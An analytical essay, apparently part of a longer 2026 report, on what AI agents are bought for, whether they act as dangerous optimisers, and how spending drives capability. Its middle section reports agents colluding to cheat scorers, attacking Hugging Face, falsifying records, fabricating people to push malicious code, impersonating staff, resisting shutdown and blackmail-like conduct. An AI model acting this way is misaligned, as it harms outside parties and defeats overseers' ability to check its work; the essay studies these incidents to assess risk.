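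Coding agents mostly do bounded jobs. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes tools that can turn a developer's description of a task into a complete pull request. A person then decides whether to accept the change. Developers advertise similarly bounded uses for the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. They promote 12 for research and summarising information, 11 for automating business workflows, and seven for operating websites, for example to fill in forms or make bookings.

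Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of the high-level objectives that agents pursue, but their index's entry requirements fell far short of running a business. They accepted a product if it could reliably take three actions in a row with software tools and work from a general description of the task.

Some products fall in between. At least six of the business platforms can run agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes. Each of these events triggers a bounded job, but the agents keep taking on new jobs without further instructions. The older trading and pricing programs are closer to having an open-ended aim, since a firm can leave them running indefinitely to make a profit, but they can only place orders or change prices.

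On this evidence, buyers pay overwhelmingly for bounded jobs. Neither Menlo's published figures nor McKinsey's separate the two kinds of delegation, so this conclusion rests on what the leading products do and how companies sell them. A bounded job can leave the method open, as in Hadfield and Koh's example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Jobs could also grow from an afternoon's programming to a months-long project without the customer deciding to buy a different kind of product.

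### How sales guide the next investment

Developers have a strong reason to improve the skills that already sell. Suppose a developer has half of both the coding market and the healthcare market, and can spend $100 million on training that would raise its sales in either one by 5%. On Menlo's figures, the extra revenue would be $850 million a year in coding and about $93 million in healthcare. That would quickly cover the training cost in coding, but would take more than a year in healthcare, even before subtracting the cost of serving customers.

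Automatic scoring also makes coding one of the easier skills to train. Better coding agents attract more customers, whose payments can fund further training. No developer has published how it divides its training budget between coding and other skills, so this loop is inferred from incentives. It fits Menlo's figures, in which spending on coding products rose from $7.3 billion in 2025 to $34 billion in 2026.

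The same skill is useful for AI research, because improving a program that trains AI models is much like improving any other software. Research also requires choosing worthwhile questions and recognising misleading results, and fixing customers' software may not develop those abilities. But a company that pays for help with its payroll system is probably also helping to fund the automated AI research that Anthropic and OpenAI are pursuing, even if it would never buy an automated researcher.

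Investors consider expected revenue as well as current sales. Big Technology reported that Anthropic is aiming at all "cognitive labor", which the company values at $40 trillion. Gartner expects worldwide software spending to be less than $1.5 trillion in 2026. An investor who believes that AI can take over paid office work therefore has a reason to fund systems much more autonomous than those most customers use now.

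Developers also earn more when agents run longer, because they usually charge by the token. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Ramp economist Kharazian argued that this pricing gives Anthropic an incentive to steer customers to expensive models even when cheaper ones are good enough.

Customers have started to resist high AI costs. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month unless they got approval for more, according to SemiAnalysis. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that businesses were reluctant to pay for Claude Fable 5, which cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. If customers settle for cheaper models, the leading developers will have less revenue to spend on developing better ones.

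Ramp's data showed no growth in token spending in August or September 2026. Two months are too few to show that demand has peaked, and 60% of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisations to increase AI investment over the next year.

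## Whether the agents being funded are dangerous optimisers

Most customers buy agents for bounded jobs, but an agent given a task that takes one afternoon may still complete it in a way no customer would accept. Until recently, people argued mostly from theory about whether any agents are dangerous optimisers. Several incidents in 2026 provided evidence, nearly all of it from tests of hacking skill.

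### Three tests of behaviour

The definition of a dangerous optimiser suggests three tests of what a model does, which can go by the names persistence, reach and override.

Persistence means that a system steers toward the same outcome even when its task, instructions and rewards change, so a single run can't show it. A coding agent that always tries to make the tests pass may only have learned a habit specific to tests. If the same agent also acted to keep its access to computers while scheduling meetings or answering complaints, it would be pursuing the same objective across different tasks.

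A system shows reach when it uses methods far beyond what the task calls for. If the task is to fix a bug, reading a manual is ordinary, but breaking into the publisher's computers to get the manual is reach. Someone has to judge what the person who set the task would have expected, and people will disagree about cases between these two.

Override means a system carries on after registering a rule, a technical barrier or a person's refusal. An agent that crosses a boundary nobody told it about shows reach. If it notes the boundary in its written reasoning and crosses it anyway, it also shows override.

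Plenty of harmless software meets one of these tests. A robotaxi heads for its passenger's destination on every trip, and a faulty program can exceed a spending limit by accident. A dangerous optimiser would meet all three, have an objective that people don't share, and be able to achieve it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 records of individual runs, which include the models' written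 reasoning.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a specified weakness in some software to retrieve hidden data. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness gave no way in. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They then worked together to get passing scores on the impossible exercises.

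Within hours, the agents could produce the hidden data without doing the exercise. However, they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was less important. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat.

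This is clear evidence of reach, because an exercise about one piece of software led to an attack on an outside company. It is also clear evidence of override, because the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

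How common the behaviour was depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 that communicated were a small minority. Many of the rest probably either had an exercise they could solve or never found the others, so their absence is weak evidence of restraint. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious.

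The evidence on persistence is mixed. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs had ended and the attack had turned up little about the scorer. An agent that sought access to other companies' computers as an end in itself would have had a reason to continue. But some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the others useful information. A system that pursued only its own score would not do that. Wijk and colleagues mention a general inclination to help "peers", which could be a habit from training rather than a goal.

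The researchers who carried out the investigation relied heavily on AI models, which they described as often unreliable, to read the enormous records. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". They also did not examine later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described as agents taking control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. His remark doesn't establish why the agents did this, which matters for judging how persistent they were.

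### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

Later in July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs.

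| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are rough because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The clean record of the other five models is also only limited reassurance, because if they misbehaved in 5% of runs on average, they would still have about a 10% chance of 44 clean runs.

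In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. After someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. No agent tried to break out of the test environment.

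AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the exercise, and that deception emerged as a by-product. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. But it behaved the same way in other runs even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the behaviour. The evidence of override is weaker than in the Hugging Face case, because AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone and couldn't be certain when they recognised that their targets were real.

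In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that a second testing organisation had found further cases, and that some attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded.

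An experiment in October shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its instructions. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the problem set, and some impersonated its staff, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The agents showed reach by probing a live website, but their refusal to stop is poor evidence of persistence because their instructions demanded it.

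All of these cases come from unusual conditions. An agent told to hack something may treat every computer it finds as part of the exercise, but an agent that processes invoices gets no such order. Still, AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent looking for a way through whenever it met an obstacle, and customers pay for the same trait when they buy an agent that keeps trying until the software works.

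### Anthropic's warnings and its own rating

Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages of its prospectus to risks. It warned that AI models, including its own, have resisted being shut down and behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The filing describes blackmail as a way to get people to "preserve the model's continued operation or access", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic's research had also found that increasingly autonomous AI models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in controlled tests.

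Resistance to shutdown can be evidence that a model has a lasting goal, because staying in operation would help with almost any objective. But a model that resists halfway through a task may only be trying to finish it. Resistance after the task was complete would be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had entered real outside systems during hacking evaluations. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. The company said it found no evidence that these models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

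The filing also warns that future, more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Lawyers have good reason to include such a warning, so it is weak evidence about current agents, but it does show that investors were told of the risk. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that its abilities could outpace safety.

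Anthropic's own risk ratings are more reassuring than its prospectus, though they have been getting worse:

- Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) put the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not completely negligible".
- In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models. It had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.
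- In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", Webull reported, partly because the hacking evaluations had made it less certain.

The August rating predates Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, and it is Anthropic's judgement of its own products. Three METR researchers reviewed the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although the reviewers wrote that they had not changed any conclusions.

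*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* criticises the reasoning behind Anthropic's ratings. Much of it depends on the claim that a model is unlikely to misbehave in secret, so that finding no evidence of a problem counts as evidence that there isn't one. How good this inference is depends on how often the company's checks would catch a misaligned model. If m is the probability of a hidden problem before the checks and d is the chance that the checks would find it, the probability after a clean result is

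m(1 − d) / (1 − md).

Suppose m is 10%. Checks that catch 90% of problems reduce it to about 1%, but checks that catch only 20% reduce it to about 8%. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, the prospectus discloses that some models behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test. If this is common, d, the share of problems caught, is lower than it seems, and a clean result is weaker evidence of safety.

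### Consistent and scattered errors

The strongest evidence against the idea that agents are dangerous optimisers comes from a study of how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether a model's mistakes point in a consistent direction. They split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the target, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence":

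error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 looks like a system with the wrong target. Its average squared error is 16, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 is just imprecise. Its average squared error is also 16, but its answers average 10, so the error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

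The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each problem. The problems included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. The difficulty of long problems does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same problem were also more incoherent, even though they succeeded about as often.

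Greater ability did not reliably make models more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors tended to become less coherent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser moving step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there consistently.

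Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary failures. But error-incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance, and long tasks also produce more error in total. In a hypothetical example, a short task has an error of 10, of which 30% is variance, and a long task has an error of 50, of which 60% is variance. The consistent error rises from 7 to 20, although its share of the total falls from 70% to 40%.

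A more important limit is that the study used tasks whose scores matched what people wanted. The paper divides bias further:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from what people intended.

As models improve, they should get closer to the training objective, and their variance should shrink. If the objective itself is wrong, the bias it causes remains, and Hägele and colleagues worry that this bias would then dominate the error. ExploitGym's impossible exercises had a similar flaw in their objective, because only cheating could earn a passing score. Hundreds of agents then worked toward the same unwanted result instead of making scattered errors.

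Groups of agents may also behave more consistently than single agents. Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. With a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, error-incoherence is 75% for one attempt and 23% for the average of ten. An agent that acts in the real world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo them, but agents can share what they learn. Wijk and colleagues thought the July group had reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Nobody tested whether the sharing made the agents' errors more consistent, but it plausibly did.

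### A score is not a lasting goal

In both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's runs, agents went far beyond their tasks, and in the Hugging Face case they knowingly broke limits. Neither case clearly shows an objective that continues after the task ends. OpenAI described the July actions as a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluations, according to Hindustan Times. The distinction matters because an objective that continues after the task gives a system different reasons to act than one that ends with it.

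An agent that pursues a score within one task favours actions that raise

E[score on this task].

Once it submits its answer, it gains nothing from further computing power, money or time. A system with a lasting goal favours actions that raise

E[G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + …],

where each G is progress toward the goal in a later period. Such a system would benefit from staying in operation after the task, hiding its intentions while people are watching and gathering resources it has no immediate use for. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking mostly concerns this kind of system.

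Pursuing a score can still do a lot of harm. Suppose breaking a limit raises an agent's chance of success by Δp, success earns a reward R, and the scorer notices the violation with probability q and imposes a penalty P. Training will tend to favour the violation when

Δp × R > q × P.

Suppose a violation adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of earning a reward of 1, and the scorer has a 3% chance of noticing and deducting 0.5. The expected gain is 0.02 and the expected penalty is 0.015, so the violation raises the expected score. If the scorer noticed 10% of the time, the expected penalty would be 0.05 and the violation would lower the expected score. Neither calculation includes the damage to an outside company, so a tiny improvement in the score can outweigh a large harm to someone else. Training can favour such violations even if the agent never does this calculation.

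The distinction is also less reassuring for longer jobs. An agent with six months to make a shop profitable might find extra computing power or hidden accounts useful, even if its objective ends with the contract, whereas an agent with an afternoon to fix a bug has little use for either. If customers move from short jobs to long projects, they will be paying for systems with more of the incentives that a lasting goal creates.

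In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to exploit scoring errors had led models to misbehave in other ways. If the same happens in the agents that companies sell, training them on badly scored tasks could produce the persistence that was mostly absent from the 2026 incidents.

Safety training can have odd effects too. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Pursuing a score does not obviously explain this case, and the behaviour could as easily be a scattered error as a sign of a goal.

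### Three readings of the evidence

One reading of this evidence is that current agents are real but immature optimisers. They already search hard for ways to reach an objective, but they lack steadiness and an objective that lasts. The July attack fits this reading well, because agents gathered information, divided up the work and dropped a line of attack that wasn't helping. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an author who took part in the investigation called the attack a major warning shot.

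Another reading is that the agents are unreliable tools, whose worst failures come from confused reasoning and badly designed tests. The impossible exercises, the mistaken instructions at AISI and the results of Hägele and colleagues all support this reading. But a system that is unreliable at its job can still be effective at finding a way to cheat, and the reading is much less convincing for agents that noted a limit, discussed it and organised hundreds of others to get around it.

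On the third reading, training has made the agents safe enough for ordinary use, and the incidents show only what happens when testers remove the safeguards. AISI did run its tests with filters switched off, and it found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Evan Hubinger, who was lead author on "Risks from Learned Optimization", now leads alignment science at Anthropic. He puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but he worries about future systems and considers the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

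The success of training seems to vary greatly between developers. Gray Swan measured how often models exploited a task's scoring without doing the task, as Fakti.bg reported in *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan sells AI security, and its scenarios presumably offer more temptation than normal work does. Even so, the low figures show that a developer can greatly reduce the behaviour. Even a low rate can cause trouble at scale, since an agent that cheats in 0.8% of such situations has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them.

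The most informative observation would be whether agents break limits more often when doing so is useful. A tester could give the same agents two versions of many unfamiliar tasks. In one version, breaking a limit would help complete the task. In the other, it would only let the agent keep running or gain access to more computers. The rates below are invented to show what each reading predicts.

| Reading | Breaks a limit when it helps the task | Breaks a limit when it helps only the agent |
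|---|---|---|
| Optimiser whose objective ends with the task | 12% | 0.5% |
| Optimiser with a lasting goal | 12% | 8% |
| Unreliable tool | 3% | 3% |
| Safe enough through training | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The July evidence is closest to the top row. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible exercises, for whom cheating was most useful, and the group stopped targeting Hugging Face when the attack no longer helped. AISI's runs fit that row less well, because some agents misbehaved when they could have solved the exercise properly. Neither case tested what agents do when breaking a limit would help only themselves, so the agents could have a lasting goal, but there is no good evidence that they do.

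Such an experiment would have to be large. Showing with about 95% confidence that a model breaks limits in under 0.1% of runs would take roughly 3,000 independent runs with no violations, since n clean runs show only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The models would also have to be unable to tell the tasks from real work. METR wants investigators to establish whether an agent would have done worse under other conditions, which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's agreement with the July investigators left out all three questions.

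## How far the amount of money changes what gets built

The main evidence on whether more money makes dangerous agents more likely, or brings them sooner, is how quickly AI has improved while spending has grown. That record suggests that money strongly affects when more capable agents arrive. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would arrive at all with less money.

Extra money affects an agent in stages. A developer buys or rents chips, runs experiments on them to find better training methods, and then uses those methods in a large training run. The resulting model makes fewer mistakes at each step, so as an agent it can complete longer tasks without an error that ruins the result. The developer can waste money at any stage, because experiments fail and a model that does better on tests may be no more useful to a customer.

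### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of the last stage is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. One way to write such a curve is

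p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a k of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour ones. The successes are not spread evenly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third.

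The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
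| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first two figures in the table come from METR's original set of tasks and the others from a larger set that it adopted in January 2026, so the table slightly exaggerates the growth. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Poleg, who tracks METR's results on a personal site, gives METR's later estimates of the doubling time as 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

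Recent time-horizon measurements are rough, and METR warns that those above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long. Earlier measurements were rough too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

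Cheating also makes models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

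Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

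A bigger doubt is whether the measure applies to ordinary work, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research tasks. It also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

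METR has begun to test this itself. In November, its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But judgement seems to be improving too, from a lower starting point. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

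### What flat spending would do

Researchers often combine hardware and methods into "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A new method that needs only a third of the computation for the same result raises effective compute as much as tripling the number of chips would.

Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms (here, training methods) become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes

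ln 1,000 / ln (5 × 3) ≈ 2.6 years.

If spending stays flat, the same money still buys better chips each year. With hardware improving 1.4 times a year, the gain takes

ln 1,000 / ln (1.4 × 3) ≈ 4.8 years.

So on these numbers, an end to growth in spending would delay the thousandfold gain by a little over two years.

The figure of 5 is at the top of an Epoch AI estimate that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) cite in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their own estimate for algorithms is about 3.5 times a year, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 37. The hardware rate of 1.4 is an assumption, equivalent to computation per dollar doubling about every two years. The rate for algorithms matters a lot to the answer:

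| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time if compute grows 5 times a year | Time if spending is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.0 years | 6.7 years |
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |

All these figures probably understate the delay, because they assume that algorithms would improve just as fast with less money. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use chips. In 2024, OpenAI used far more compute for experiments and other research than for final training runs. If spending stops growing, the number of experiments researchers can run grows more slowly too.

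Whitfill and colleagues built this into a model. They let A stand for the efficiency of algorithms, E for the compute spent on experiments and C for training compute. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, and algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ Eᶺ, where the exponent on E is a positive constant λ.

The first term allows for ideas becoming harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Eventually, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of E. If experiments and training keep the same shares of total compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

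In the example above, compute growing 1.4 times a year is growing 21% as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as compute growing 5 times a year. Algorithmic progress would slow by the same proportion, from 3 times a year to about 1.26 times, so the thousandfold gain would take about 12 years instead of 4.8.

The true figure is probably between those two. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that only compute limits research. When they included researchers, with staff numbers still growing, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, and developers would probably also hire more slowly if their budgets stopped growing.

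### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family used the same training methods throughout, so differences between its members should mainly reflect compute. After an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data, one shared slope explained about 95% of the variation within the groups they compared. They put the slope at about 0.454, which means

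horizon multiple = (effective compute multiple)⁰·⁴⁵⁴.

A thousandfold gain in effective compute would therefore multiply the time horizon by about 23, or four and a half doublings. Over 2.6 years, that is a doubling roughly every seven months, which matches the trend Kwa and colleagues found. The match is reassuring, but two model families are weak evidence, and the largest models gained somewhat less than the line predicts.

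Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, an agent that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

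The forecast's dates are outdated. If Opus 4.6 really had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and horizons double every four months, they would reach a working month of 167 hours in about mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. The forecast is more useful for estimating how much progress depends on compute than for predicting dates.

The example's growth rates are too slow to produce the doubling every four months seen since 2024. One possible explanation for the faster pace is a shift toward reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes OpenAI's published measurements of how well its models predict text. GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training.

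A small item in a budget can grow much faster than the whole budget, but only until it makes up a large share of it. For this reason, *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the growth of time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all compute.

AI that speeds up AI research could also weaken the link between money and progress. METR studied this speedup in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to the company. Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused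 it.

This doesn't mean Anthropic could have managed with flat spending. Its training compute could have kept growing at the old rate, and its total spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Still, the finding matters for the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which explicitly rules out a "software-only singularity", meaning recursive self-improvement so fast that progress no longer depends on adding chips. If such a loop begins, cutting investment would slow progress much less than the model predicts, though cutting it beforehand could still delay the loop's start.

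### Why share and amount differ

Risk can stay about the same, or even rise, when a larger share of AI investment goes to narrow systems. Suppose a frontier agent (one at the leading edge of ability) costs $30 billion to develop. In one year investors spend $100 billion on AI, half of it on general systems. A few years later they spend $600 billion, but only 10% of it on general systems. Spending on general systems has still risen from $50 billion to $60 billion, which is enough to develop two such agents.

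Even a permanent cut in the amount may buy less time than it appears to. If general developers lost 90% of their compute but what remained kept growing 5 times a year, they would regain the old level in

ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years.

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, each stage of progress would eventually arrive about 1.4 years late. Slower growth delays progress more the longer it lasts, so estimates of the effect of a policy or a market crash should focus mainly on how it changes growth.

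Separate budgets also support the same technology. Nvidia first sold its graphics chips mainly to video game players, whose purchases helped pay for the designs that AI developers later adopted. A robotaxi company that orders chips today helps cover the fixed cost of the next design, and a data centre owner can switch from a customer building narrow systems to one building general agents. Open-weight models transfer ability more directly. If investors left the field, those models would remain available, and people could still build agents with them.

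The transfer also works in the other direction. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 did better on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, than most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a simulated robot is easier to control than a real one. But if general models keep improving at this, customers who want a robot for a narrow task may increasingly buy it from a developer of general models.

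### Rivals and the pressure to release

Money also affects how careful developers can be without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), gives the classic model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

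A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival winning safely as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses

s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. If an investor then helps the second team halve the gap, the chance rises to 80%. The effect of an investment therefore depends on who receives it, since the same money given to the leader would have widened the gap and made caution cheaper.

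If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, it cannot adjust its safety to a narrow lead. For n teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with e equal to 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Every capability is public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

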